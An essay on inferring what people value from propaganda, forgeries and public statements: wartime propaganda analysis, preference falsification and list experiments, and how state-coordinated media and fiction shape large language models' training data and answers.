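The diary is a doubtful source. Doob thought that Goebbels was too crafty to confide in a secretary and must have had future readers in mind. But in spot checks, Doob found that the diary matched what German newspapers and radio put out at the time, so it can be treated as a guide to Goebbels's methods but not to his private feelings.

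### A test against captured records

During the Second World War, a unit of the US Federal Communications Commission listened to German broadcasts and tried to infer what the Nazi leaders were planning. Many of the analysts were academics, according to the CIA's *FBIS Against the Axis*. They included Hans Speier, a German émigré who had already studied his former country's propaganda. Alexander George, another of the wartime analysts, later compared their inferences with captured German documents, especially Goebbels's diary.

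George thought of a broadcast as the last link in a chain:

situation → leaders' estimates and expectations → policy → propaganda goal → technique → content of the broadcast

The analysts worked backwards along it. In outline, their reasoning went as follows:

1. Compare the broadcast with what the same outlet said earlier in similar circumstances, and note what has changed.
2. Ask what propaganda goal would account for the change.
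3. Ask what policy, expectation or event would give the propagandist that goal.
4. Imagine that the policy or the situation had been different, and ask whether the broadcast would have been different too.

The last step is an informal version of the likelihood ratio. In *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis*, George (1956) compared this step to a mental experiment.

British analysts used similar reasoning when German radio began to promise revenge for Allied bombing. Some senior Allied officers suspected that the launch sites in northern France were a hoax. *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, the CIA's review of George's 1959 book, recounts that the analysts assumed Goebbels would not deliberately mislead his own public about such a weapon, and concluded that one existed. They also reasoned that he would not promise revenge more than about three months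 before he could deliver it. The weapon was the V-1 flying bomb. George found partial support for the analysis in Goebbels's diary entry for September 1943, which records that British air raids had set the preparations back by four to eight weeks.

This inference depended on the judgement that ordinary Germans wanted revenge, since Goebbels would not otherwise have promised it, and that he expected them to resent a broken promise.

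The CIA's *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology* (1988), a memorandum on the history of this work, reports that George judged 81% of the American analysts' inferences to be accurate. That figure covers only the inferences he could score, and the surviving documents may have made some kinds easier to score than others. Even when he could check an inference against documents, scoring it could require judgement. When German broadcasts to Brazil changed in 1942, analysts suspected a plan for military action, and German submarines sank several Brazilian ships that August. George found naval plans for the attack but no direct proof that the broadcasts were connected to them.

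A percentage of correct answers is also hard to interpret unless we know how hard the questions were. If an army launches offensives in two months of the year, someone who predicts no attack every month is right 83% of the time. At least some of the wartime questions were hard. In May 1943, an American general returned from meetings in Washington with the assessment that Germany was about to attack Russia on a "monstrous" scale. That summer's offensive was limited, and George used the case to show what propaganda analysis could add.

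Analysts can miss evidence in propaganda when they are looking for something else. In 1942, American analysts did worse than the British at recognising German worries about an Allied landing in North Africa. The CIA review explains that nobody had told the Americans to look for such worries, so they kept searching the broadcasts for signs of concern about northern Europe.

George's result is thus fairly good evidence that analysts can infer a sponsor's plans and expectations from its propaganda. He did not test whether they could infer the public's values. Captured government documents would not have been enough for that test, which would need an independent record of what the public cared about, such as opinion surveys from the same months.

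### Preparing people for something they may hate

George distinguished actions that would shock a regime's own people from actions they would welcome, a distinction that bears directly on the public's values. His examples of shocking actions include an unexpected declaration of war, the trial of national leaders for treason, and the use of a weapon that offends the public's morals. His examples of welcome actions include a victory and a larger food ration.

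A regime has reason to prepare people for a shock, and the preparation shows where it expects moral objections. It would not need weeks of explanation before increasing rations. If newspapers printed a month of stories about enemy atrocities before the government used poison gas, the government probably believed its people thought gas was wrong. This is better evidence than a speech in praise of mercy, because the government had to spend time and newspaper space on overcoming the objection.

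A lack of preparation is weaker evidence that the public did not object, because the regime may have wanted to surprise an enemy. The 1951 CIA report suggested that North Korea wanted surprise when it invaded the South. The invasion came without a plausible pretext and must have embarrassed the many propagandists who had been campaigning for peace.

### Why George did not rely on counting

The wartime unit began by classifying and counting the content of propaganda. Harold Graves, who helped to set up the unit, had no idea how to analyse propaganda until someone told him that this was the scientific approach. The analysts soon began to recognise patterns and draw inferences without counting, and they abandoned an elaborate coding system devised by the psychologist Jerome Bruner and others. According to the 1988 CIA memorandum, the counting methods of the political scientist Harold Lasswell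 simplified too much and took too long for urgent work.

George also argued, according to Terrazas, that inferences about meaning and purpose are stronger than counts of content. The same words can have different causes, so the analyst has to ask why this speaker would use them now. In 1944, Graves gave Congress the example of a father who asks his son who won a fight. The boy answers that the other boy didn't fight fair, and the father knows that his son lost. Graves suggested that a burst of German atrocity stories might likewise mean that the war was going badly for Germany.

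Chinese warnings show that counting threats can mislead. In 1971 China issued its 496th "serious warning" about American aircraft in its airspace. The previous 495 had led to no retaliation, so an analyst could safely expect none this time, but a program that measured hostility by the number of warnings would have put it at a peak. In December 1978, a search of the files found that China was using threats against Vietnam that it had not used since it invaded India in 1962. Chinese troops entered Vietnam two months later.

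These examples suggest that comparison with past use is more informative than raw totals, but they don't rule out counting. The father's inference about the fight also depends on experience of how boys talk when they win. The CIA reviewer of George's book thought the real question was how best to combine counting with judgement. A computer can now search a complete archive for the last time a government used a particular threat, a task for which the analysts needed a roomful of files. Distinguishing a real threat from an empty formula still requires a record of what happened after the threat was made.

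Terrazas reports that one CIA office called it "dangerous" to draw conclusions from propaganda about anything beyond the propaganda itself. Yet in November 1950, analysts who relied solely on an unusual Chinese propaganda campaign estimated that at least 100,000 Chinese troops had entered Korea. Other agencies estimated 18,000, and the propaganda analysts were much closer to the actual number.

### Propaganda that nobody has to believe

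A propagandist may not care whether people believe him, though we have assumed so far that he does. In *Ambiguities of Domination*, the political scientist Lisa Wedeen (1999) described how official praise in Syria under President Hafez al-Assad credited him with every kind of excellence and even called him the country's "premier pharmacist". Hardly anyone can have believed this, including the people who wrote it. Wedeen argued that the praise still helped to keep Assad in power, because making people repeat obvious nonsense in public showed them how thoroughly the regime controlled them.

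Haifeng Huang (2015) made a related argument in *Propaganda as Signaling*. A government needs money, organisation and control over its officials to fill schools, streets and television with one message. A weak government could not manage it, so citizens who laugh at the message may still conclude that resistance is hopeless. Crawford and Sobel's result about costless messages does not apply because citizens infer the government's strength from the expense. In a survey of Chinese university students, Huang found that those more familiar with official propaganda were not more satisfied with the government, but were more likely to think it strong and less willing to protest. This is a correlation, and students who already thought the government strong may have paid more attention to its messages. Still, it is what the theory predicts and is hard to reconcile with successful persuasion.

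A serious objection to inferring an audience's values from propaganda is that officials may say the same things whatever the audience values. If Assad's officials would have called him a great pharmacist whether or not Syrians admired pharmacists, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the praise is no evidence of what Syrians admired. A machine that took the praise as an appeal to popular values would still infer that Syrians wanted a ruler skilled in pharmacy.

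The objection also weakens inferences from ordinary-looking posters, because an observer may not know whether a poster is meant to persuade or to display power. Suppose half of the regime's posters about grain are attempts to persuade and half are displays of power, and that a display would mention children with probability 0.3 whatever the townspeople care about. The probability that a poster mentions children is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4 if the townspeople prize children's welfare, and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2 if they do not. The ratio of these probabilities is 2, down from 5, even for a regime that never misjudges its audience.

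Variation and plausibility help to distinguish propaganda meant to persuade from propaganda meant to display power. Propagandists who want to persuade usually tell townspeople and villagers different things, and drop claims that people laugh at. A regime displaying its power can tell everyone the same thing for decades. It also has less reason to avoid absurd claims, because people who repeat a plausible claim may simply believe it, which would make their obedience less obvious.

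Internal records can reveal what officials were trying to achieve. Goebbels collected reports on what people thought and concluded that Germans wanted entertainment as well as instruction from the radio. If a ministry's files contain only attendance figures for rallies and lists of shops that failed to hang the leader's portrait, its officials were probably checking obedience.

It also matters whether the audience could stop listening. The 1951 CIA report suggested that Soviet broadcasts were dull partly because propagandists at home spoke to people who could hardly avoid listening. Foreign listeners can switch off the radio, so broadcasts abroad are more likely to be attempts to persuade. If a regime praises its leader's genius at home but talks to foreigners about bread prices, the foreign broadcasts are better evidence of what it thinks its listeners want.

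Many messages both persuade and intimidate. A regime may choose a framing that persuades some people and then print it on every wall to intimidate the rest. The framing is then evidence about the audience, but the number of copies is mostly evidence about the regime. Neither shows what citizens who repeated the official line privately felt.

### What a forger thought people wanted

An exposed forgery is still evidence about the people it was made for. The Pascal letters that Vrain-Lucas supplied to Chasles are worthless as evidence about Pascal, but they suggest that the forger thought a French scholar would want to see a Frenchman credited with discovering the law of gravitation before Newton. He was right about Chasles. Rauschning's invented conversations likewise suggest what he thought readers in 1939 were ready to believe about Hitler.

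A forgery that sells repeatedly is better evidence of what a public wants than one that sells once, because a single buyer may be eccentric. Its later uses can also reveal something about the people who revive it. The *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery from the early twentieth century, purports to record a Jewish plot to rule the world. Doob notes that Goebbels's staff revived it in 1943, when they wanted an antisemitic campaign after the fall of Tunis. They evidently thought it would still find willing readers. But German journalists had failed to collect fresh anti-Jewish material, so the choice may also reflect a shortage of anything else to print.

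## Estimating the gap between public statements and private preferences

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for publicly stating a preference that differs from one's private one because of social or political pressure. A Syrian who praised President Assad at a rally and cursed him at home was doing this. In *Private Truths, Public Lies*, quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, Kuran defines a private preference as what a person would express without social pressure. Archives mostly hold public statements, so anyone who infers values from them needs some idea of how far those statements differ from private preferences.

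### What people gain and lose by conforming

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) models how a person decides which side to support in public. Other people reward or punish the choice, and the rewards for joining a side grow with the number of its supporters. Hiding a view also causes psychological discomfort, which grows with the difference between what the person says and thinks. Kuran assumes that people ignore the effect of their choice on who governs, because one person's support makes almost no difference.

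Suppose the regime that seized the farmers' grain asks ten townspeople to sign a declaration of support. Let x be a person's private view of the seizure, from 0 for complete support to 1 for complete opposition, and let S be the share of the town that they expect to refuse. In a simplified version of Kuran's model,

payoff from signing = (1 − S) + (1 − x)

payoff from refusing = S + x

The first term in each line is reputation and the second is integrity. Refusing is at least as good as signing when S is at least 1 − x. A person whose private opposition is 0.8 will therefore refuse once they expect 20% of the town to refuse, and this percentage is their threshold.

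Two people with the same private view can make contradictory public statements because they differ in how much they care about their reputation. Rasmusen (1998), reviewing Kuran's book, imagines a man who privately favours position 30 on a scale of 100 but would be best regarded if he declared 70. He may declare 30 if he cares little about his reputation, and 70 if he cares a lot.

### How one threshold can change the record

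Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applied this theory to the East European revolutions of 1989. A ten-person example in the same style shows how much can depend on one person. Suppose the townspeople's thresholds, in per cent, are

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

The first person refuses to sign regardless of what the others do, so 10% of the town has refused. The other nine all have thresholds above 10%, so they sign.

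Now suppose the second person's private opposition to the seizure is 0.9 instead of 0.8. Their threshold falls to 10%, so they join the first person in refusing to sign. With 20% refusing, the third person refuses too. That is enough for the fourth, and so on until nine people have refused. Only the last person, who supports the seizure completely, still signs.

Average private opposition is 0.53 in the first case and 0.54 in the second, and five people lean against the seizure in both. Yet the first archive would hold nine signatures and the second only one. The first would overstate support for the seizure, since four of the people who signed lean against it, and the second would understate support, since three of those who refused lean in favour.

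A small change does not always have such a large effect. If the third person's threshold had been 30%, the refusals would have stopped at two.

The same set of thresholds can produce different outcomes. *Threshold Models* (2009) describes a group of ten in which nobody will act alone and one person will never act. If the members expect three or fewer to take part, participation falls to zero. If they expect four, it stays at four, and if they expect five or more, it grows to nine. Ornstein's *Tipping Points* gives a simpler case. If everyone in a classroom is furious but will protest only if at least one other person does, nobody protests.

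The sociologist Mark Granovetter introduced models of this kind in 1978 in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. He stressed that groups with similar average preferences can behave very differently, because the outcome depends on the exact distribution of thresholds. An observer therefore cannot infer what a crowd's members wanted from the crowd's behavior alone.

The people involved may know no more about private preferences than outside observers do. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. According to Kuran, even Ayatollah Khomeini, who was organising the revolution from exile, told close associates the following spring that the Shah would survive. In Conversable Economist's *Interview with Cass Sunstein on Abrupt and Unpredictable Social Change* (2019), the legal scholar says that Iranians who joined the revolt were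 amazed at themselves, and that people probably don't know their own thresholds. Elsewhere, Sunstein quotes a former Nazi who said "How would anybody know?" about whether ordinary Germans opposed Hitler.

Kuran's theory is hard to test on past revolutions because nobody recorded the thresholds. People may have come out in 1989 because it was safer, rather than because their neighbours had. Communist governments had used force against uprisings in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, but mostly did not in 1989. Under either explanation, public behaviour changed much faster than private opinion probably did.

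Researchers have begun to measure thresholds directly. *Eliciting Thresholds for Interdependent Behavior* reports a survey of more than 5,000 American adults, with payments designed to elicit how many others would have to support affirmative action before they would support it themselves. When federal support for the policy changed, these thresholds shifted, although people's beliefs and the benefits they saw in the policy stayed the same. A historian with only their public statements might have concluded that their opinion of the policy had changed.

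### The list experiment

The most common way to measure preference falsification among living people is the list experiment, which lets them express an opinion without revealing it to the interviewer. Suppose a pollster randomly divides the grain regime's citizens into two groups. The first group reads four harmless statements, such as "I enjoy fishing", and each person says how many they agree with, but not which. The second group reads the same four statements plus a fifth, "I support the seizure of grain".

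The first group agrees with 2.10 statements on average and the second with 2.75. Because the lists were assigned at random, the two groups should agree with the harmless statements equally often. The difference of 0.65 must then come from the fifth statement, so about 65% of people support the seizure. If 85% say they support it when a pollster asks them directly, the gap is 20 percentage points.

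The protection is incomplete, because someone who agrees with all five statements, or with none, reveals their view by giving the number. Pollsters therefore try to choose harmless statements so that few people would agree with all of them or none of them.

The method also assumes that people count a long list as carefully as a short one. Suppose one person in ten overlooks a statement they agree with when the list has five items, but nobody does when it has four. The second group's average falls to 2.65 and the estimate of support falls to 55%, an error researchers call artificial deflation. The gap then grows to 30 points, and a third of that apparent falsification is due to miscounting.

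### Support for Putin

In January 2015, researchers asked about 1,600 Russians how many politicians on a list they supported. Half saw three names, and the others saw the same three and Vladimir Putin. The difference between the two averages, 1.11 and 1.92, implies that 81% supported Putin. When asked directly, 86% said they did. *Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) concluded from this and similar experiments that most of the support was sincere. The list estimate is uncertain, with a range of 70% to 91%, because the answers about the other politicians add noise.

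The same researchers repeated the work between 2020 and 2022 and found much larger gaps. In February 2021, 63% of Russians said they supported Putin when asked directly, but the list experiment's estimate was only 40%. The larger gaps could suggest, but don't prove, that more Russians had begun to hide their opposition as repression grew.

*Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) tests this with placebo experiments, which use the same method on figures whom Russians have little reason to fear discussing. In March 2021, support for the former Cuban leader Fidel Castro was 56% by direct questioning and 34% by the list method. That June, support for Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader who died in 1982, was 61% by direct questioning and 39% by the list method. Artificial deflation is a better explanation for these gaps than a fifth of Russians pretending to admire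 Castro, and it probably affected the estimates for Putin too.

A rough correction is to subtract the placebo gap from the gap for Putin. The June 2022 survey, carried out four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, used two kinds of list:

| Other items on the list | Gap for Putin | Gap for Castro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political figures | 21 points | 14 points | 7 points |
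| Everyday statements | 29 points | 31 points | −2 points |

Each gap has a margin of error of about nine points or more, so neither gap is clearly distinguishable from zero. The correction also assumes that people overlook Putin's name as often as Castro's, which nobody has shown.

List experiments did not reveal hidden support for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. After his arrest in early 2021, 20% to 22% of Russians said they supported him when asked directly, and the list estimates ranged from 15% to 23%. But his true support may have been higher if artificial deflation lowered the list estimates.

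Frye and colleagues judge that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, but they do not rule out some falsification. They recommend including a placebo in every list experiment and write that without one they might have made very strong and possibly very wrong claims.

### Support for the Chinese government

Estimates for China vary more. Hickel's *Support for government in China* collects several. In a 2013 survey, trust in the national government was only 4 points lower in a list experiment than in direct answers. Later experiments found that 62% trusted national leaders, 66% had confidence in the national government, and 77% supported the central government. Some of this variation must come from differences between the questions, since a person can trust a government without supporting its leader.

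Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) found the largest gaps. They ran two online surveys in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 people chosen to match the census on age, gender, income and province. When asked directly in June, 94% said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership, but the list estimates were between 65% and 70%. More than 85% agreed when asked directly that China's system of government is best, compared with a list estimate of just over 50%.

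Carter, Carter and Schick regard their estimates of support as upper limits, because people who fear online surveillance may not trust even a list. Artificial deflation would instead make support look too low. Their harmless items were statements, as they were on the Russian lists, which lowered measured support for Castro by 31 points. The Russian figure cannot simply be subtracted from a Chinese one, but it is as large as the gap for Xi. A placebo list in China, perhaps about a foreign politician people can safely praise or criticise, would show how much of the gap is real.

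Another method uses refusals to answer. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) compares how often people say "don't know" or give no answer when asked about the regime with how often they do so when asked harmless political questions. If 12% avoid the regime questions and 5% avoid the harmless ones, about 7% are probably keeping quiet out of caution. This method misses people who lie instead, and it may count people who find questions about the regime harder. The same study mentions experiments in which Chinese citizens did not give more politically correct answers when told that the Communist Party was connected with the survey, which is some evidence against widespread fear.

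### When private views follow public ones

A leader's apparent popularity may change what people privately think of him, but all these methods treat the private preference as something fixed that people either reveal or hide. *Endogenous Popularity* (2024) reports experiments in four Russian surveys in which giving people different information about Putin's popularity changed how many said they supported him.

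In *How popular is Putin, really?*, Buckley, Marquardt and Reuter conclude that Russians who believe Putin is losing popularity turn away from him themselves. Respondents might only have been adjusting their answers to fit in, so the researchers combined their experiments with list experiments. They conclude that a wish to give the expected answer explains only part of the change.

If that is right, a false show of unanimous support can make some of that support real. The townspeople who signed the grain declaration reluctantly may have persuaded others that the seizure was reasonable. Those others sincerely supported it, but they might have stopped if they had known how the rest felt. A machine that learned their preference correctly could still be wrong to treat it as a stable value.

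### People who can no longer be surveyed

None of these surveys provides a correction for older records. We cannot use a gap measured in Moscow in 2021 to work out how many people meant what they wrote to a Soviet newspaper in 1937. A historian studying the dead has to compare what the same people, or similar people, said and did under different pressures.

In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), the political scientist James Scott compared what subordinates say in front of powerful people, which he called the public transcript, with what they say when the powerful cannot hear them, which he called the hidden transcript. A tenant may thank the landlord to his face and mock him in the tavern. The landlord also has a hidden transcript, which he shares with other landlords. Parts of the tenants' hidden transcript may reach the public in disguise, as rumours, songs or folk tales about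 a clever servant.

Scott warned against assuming that people lie to the powerful and tell the truth to one another. If the other farmers in the tavern curse the grain seizure, one who thinks it fair has good reason to curse it too. Kuran's model applies to him as it does to the townspeople, except that his reputation depends on the other farmers.

Private letters need the same caution. Suppose a townsman signed the declaration, then wrote to his brother that the seizure was robbery. If the brother is a farmer who lost his grain, an opponent of the seizure might write this with probability 0.8, and a supporter might write it to keep the peace with probability 0.4. The likelihood ratio in favour of opposition is only 2. Writing the same thing to a cousin in the ministry would go against his interest, so the probabilities might be 0.2 and 0.02, which gives a ratio of 10.

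Comparing public and private statements works well for Khomeini, who insisted in public that the monarchy was about to collapse but doubted it in private. A leader has reason to exaggerate his chances to the public and much less reason to understate them to his closest associates, so the private doubts are better evidence of what he believed. But a sincere statement can still be wrong about other people. Two days before the Russian monarchy fell in 1917, Tsarina Alexandra dismissed the general strike in the capital as a "hooligan movement" and thought the strikers would probably stay at home if the weather were colder. She probably meant it, so her remark is good evidence of her own attitude, but it is very poor evidence of what the strikers wanted. The private papers most likely to reach an archive also tend to come from powerful people like her.

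Writing anonymously removes much of the pressure to protect one's reputation. If signed letters to a newspaper praise a grain seizure and unsigned ones condemn it, fear is a likely reason for the difference. But anonymity also lets someone with a grudge accuse a neighbour of hoarding without having to defend the accusation, and lets one person send twenty letters in different handwriting. People who bother to write anonymously may also feel more strongly than those who don't. A secret ballot avoids some of these problems because each person votes once, and Kuran uses it as his standard for a private preference. It is useful only if voters had a real choice and believed the ballot was secret.

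A third possibility is to compare what people said before and after a regime fell. The old punishments have gone by then, but new ones may have replaced them. Kuran observes that revolutionary regimes invariably start their own campaigns of repression and indoctrination. In the ten-person example, three people who leaned towards the seizure ended up refusing to sign, and they would have good reason to say later that they had always hated it. People's memories may also change to fit the outcome. A diary entry from before the fall is better evidence than a memoir from after it, provided the writer did not revise the diary.

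The fall of a regime sometimes opens its secret records. Communist Czechoslovakia conducted opinion polls and circulated the results in a bulletin. A note in *Now out of Never* quotes a warning, printed in every issue, that pollsters must not show the bulletin even to friends and acquaintances. Secrecy gave officials less reason to falsify the results but did not reduce respondents' fear.

Actions that involve risk or sacrifice can be better evidence than any of these statements. Suppose that in a year 2% of the regime's opponents flee across the border, and 0.5% of everyone else leaves for work, to escape debts or to join a relative. Opponents are then four times as likely to leave as other people are, so leaving is evidence of opposition. Staying is almost no evidence that someone was content, because other people are only about 1.02 times as likely to stay as opponents are (0.995 / 0.98).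 Most opponents stay, perhaps because they have small children or no money for the journey.

Smuggling is ambiguous evidence of what people privately value because it usually pays. A man who smuggles banned prayer books may be devout or may just want the profit. If he could have made more money smuggling tobacco, with the same penalty if caught, devotion becomes a more likely reason. A historian would have to find out the prices of both goods and whether the smuggler knew anyone who could sell him tobacco.

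Loyalty can be risky too. Kuran notes that some of the Shah's supporters held out at great risk even after he had been deposed. Almost anyone could have praised the Shah in 1975, but someone who still praised him in the spring of 1979, when it was dangerous, probably meant it.

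## Propaganda and fiction in the training data of language models

A historian reading a speech in praise of the Shah can find out that a minister gave it in 1975, but a language model trained on the same speech usually gets only the words. Developers collect most training text from the web, where there is seldom reliable information about who wrote a page, why they wrote it, or whether the events in it happened. Because the model learns to predict text, a phrase that occurs a thousand times has much the same effect whether one ministry or a thousand people wrote it.

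Suppose the regime that seized the farmers' grain sends newspapers a script praising the seizure, and 600 web pages reprint it. Another 400 pages are written independently, of which 100 praise the seizure and 300 criticize it. A model trained on all 1,000 pages would correctly learn that 70% of what is written about the seizure is praise, but only 25% of the independently written pages praise it. A researcher who used the model's output to estimate public opinion would be counting one script as 600 separate opinions. Historians avoid this error by grouping copies together, but a finished model has no list of the pages behind an answer.

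### State-coordinated text in Chinese training data

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this problem through six studies, five of them about China. They began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political thought. They looked for the same text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training data taken from the web. They counted a page as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with an article that human readers generally suspected copying.

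About 3.1 million pages matched, which is 1.64% of the total and roughly 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so most of the text reached the collection through other websites. CulturaX had already been deduplicated, but many pages that repeated the same passage within different text evidently remained.

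Companies rarely publish the training data of their commercial models, so the second study tested whether those models had memorised text from state-coordinated media. The researchers chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of such media, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it completed the phrase almost exactly. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The models were therefore very probably trained on state-coordinated text, though the test does not show how much.

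### From training text to answers

In the third study, Waight and colleagues further trained copies of Llama 2 13B, a small open model whose original training data contained very little Chinese. They trained one copy on news that the government had scripted, another on unscripted news about the same topics from state-controlled media, and a third on other Chinese web pages. They then asked each copy political questions in Chinese and used GPT-4o to judge whether its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's.

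After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's new answer was more favourable than the original almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was a democracy.

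The comparison with unscripted news is the most informative part of the experiment, because it shows that the scripts had an effect beyond that of Chinese news in general. The size of the effect is less certain, because the last text used in training tends to influence a model most, and this model was trained on the scripted news after nearly everything else. Commercial developers mix their sources differently, so the experiment shows a plausible mechanism but doesn't measure how strong it is in their models.

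The fourth study put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. The researchers translated the answers so that judges could not tell which language each had come from. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 and judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions not about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions from real users.

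The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language, so most text in that language probably comes from that country. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the country's own language than in English.

Scripts are only one possible reason for this. People in those countries may sincerely approve of their governments or be afraid to criticise them online, and censors may delete criticism. Each of these would make the surviving text more favourable. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between countries is only a correlation, and that each of their studies could have a more innocent explanation. They argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. This is a reasonable case that such control affects what models write, but it does not separate propaganda from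 fear or sincere approval, which anyone inferring the values of Chinese speakers from a model would need to do.

Most of these audits used models from 2024 or earlier. Solomon Messing, one of the paper's authors, reports that the main findings held when the team repeated the work on current models. Press freedom and pro-government tone had a very strong negative correlation (−0.89). Every current model still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Newer models also completed far more of the memorised phrases. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was overwhelmingly favourable to China in both languages.

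### When the bias is stronger in English

Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, reports that DeepSeek Chat was more biased in English than in Chinese. Biased Chinese web pages alone would not explain this, because they should make models more biased in Chinese. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, asked 17 models ten questions in both languages, such as "Is Taiwan a country?" An answer passed if it acknowledged Taiwan's self-government and avoided a list of phrases associated with Chinese government propaganda. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 each passed all ten questions in English and eight in Chinese, which fits the *Nature* study. DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese and only one in English.

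Ko suggests that the model's developers may have tuned its English answers to promote Beijing's position abroad, but calls this speculative. A simpler possibility is that the model drew more on Taiwanese writing when answering the Chinese questions, because they used traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan but not in mainland China. Ko did not test simplified characters.

The evidence is also thin. The gap for DeepSeek Chat rests on four questions. Ko's statistical test gives a probability of 0.046 that a difference at least this large would arise by chance, while an exact version of the test, which suits such small numbers better, gives 0.125. Ko also states that 15 of the 17 models were biased, but the published scores differ between languages for only 12.

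The benchmark is still a reminder that training text is only one influence on a chatbot's answers. Developers tune a model after its main training, and a company may filter questions before they reach it. Qwen3 Max, for example, returned error messages to some of Ko's questions. An answer about what Chinese speakers value may therefore reflect decisions by the company that runs the chatbot.

### Fiction that has lost its label

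Training data includes many novels. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) cites an estimate that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction. OpenAI's first GPT model was trained on seven thousand novels.

A human reader can tell from a novel's cover that its events are invented, but developers often cut long texts into pieces, so a model may encounter the middle of a revenge tale without the title page. A sentence such as "He had it coming, and the whole quay knew it" could equally come from a novel, a letter or a newspaper. *HALoGEN* (2025), a study of false statements by language models, lists among the causes of error statements that made sense in their original document but lose their meaning when a model repeats them alone. The equivalent mistake about values would be to treat a scene in which the tale's neighbours toast the murderer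 as the opinion of real neighbours.

Models learn what invented documents contain. *FictionalQA* (2025) found that training on such documents made models better at answering questions about them, but no better at real trivia. A model may learn the contents without learning that they are fictional.

Chatbots can repeat a claim as fact even when its source explicitly labels it as false. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how researchers published information about a made-up condition called bixonimania, which chatbots then presented as real. The researchers' papers thanked a professor at "The Starfleet Academy" and, as Mind Matters recounts, stated that "this entire paper is made up". The chatbots started repeating the claim within weeks, which suggests that at least some found the papers through web search and not in their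 training data.

### Filtering and what it removes

The most direct remedy is to leave suspect text out. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde did this when it built a model for 34 European languages. Tilde first excluded websites on lists of known propaganda outlets. The remaining Russian text still included a good deal of propaganda against Ukraine and the West, so Tilde sorted that text by vocabulary into 200 clusters and removed those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. The removed clusters made up about 5% of the Russian documents.

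This second filter selects by topic regardless of author, so it could remove a soldier's mother's writing against the war, a family's memories of the siege of Leningrad and a gay teenager's blog along with the propaganda. That loss may be acceptable in a model meant to write good Latvian and Polish, but it would be serious in one meant to learn what Russians care about, because the filter discards critics' opinions on the subjects where they disagree with the state. Filtering by a list of websites is more precise but misses copies on other sites. In the Chinese data, a list of known government and news sites would have caught only 12% of the matching pages.

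Filtering also destroys evidence, such as what a careful reader could infer about the townspeople from the grain poster. Removing novels would lose evidence of readers' shared judgements, and might also make a model worse at representing people in general. Roland and So compared a version of the language model BERT trained on Wikipedia alone with one trained on Wikipedia and novels, and concluded that fiction mainly contributes the ability to produce plausible people who do not exist.

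### Catalogues of state media

Developers could instead keep the text and record where it came from. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages, found by searching two public collections of training data for the web addresses of known outlets. The catalogue labels each outlet by how much its government controls it, so the BBC and the Russian broadcaster RT fall into different groups.

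State media made up 0.2% to 0.6% of English pages, but 7.8% of Belarusian pages and 17.8% of Uyghur pages. In both Belarusian and Uyghur, about three-fifths of the state-media pages came from government-controlled outlets. A model's answers in Uyghur may therefore draw heavily on text from a few newsrooms.

Among English state-media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the recent part of this rise mainly to independent outlets blocking web crawlers, while controlled outlets mostly still allowed them. They classified outlets by their 2025 status in every year, although some outlets' status had changed. The share also rises when outlets are classified by their 2022 status, from 33% to 82%.

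Identifying state media by web address misses text that other sites have copied. Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 0.2% of Chinese pages, whereas Waight and colleagues matched 1.64% by comparing the text itself. The two teams used different collections and definitions, so the figures are not directly comparable, but widespread copying would produce a gap in this direction. Comparing text catches more copies, but it requires the original scripts, which researchers have for very few governments.

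A catalogue can also help when a model looks up documents before answering. Li and colleagues tested four models from 2024 on questions about disputed territories such as Crimea. When a model was given only state media articles from the country whose language the question was in, its answers tended to differ more between languages. The effect was greatest for English articles aimed at foreigners. Pooling articles from all the countries that claimed a territory made the answers more consistent but less accurate when judged against Wikipedia, the researchers' standard.

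### Training with source labels

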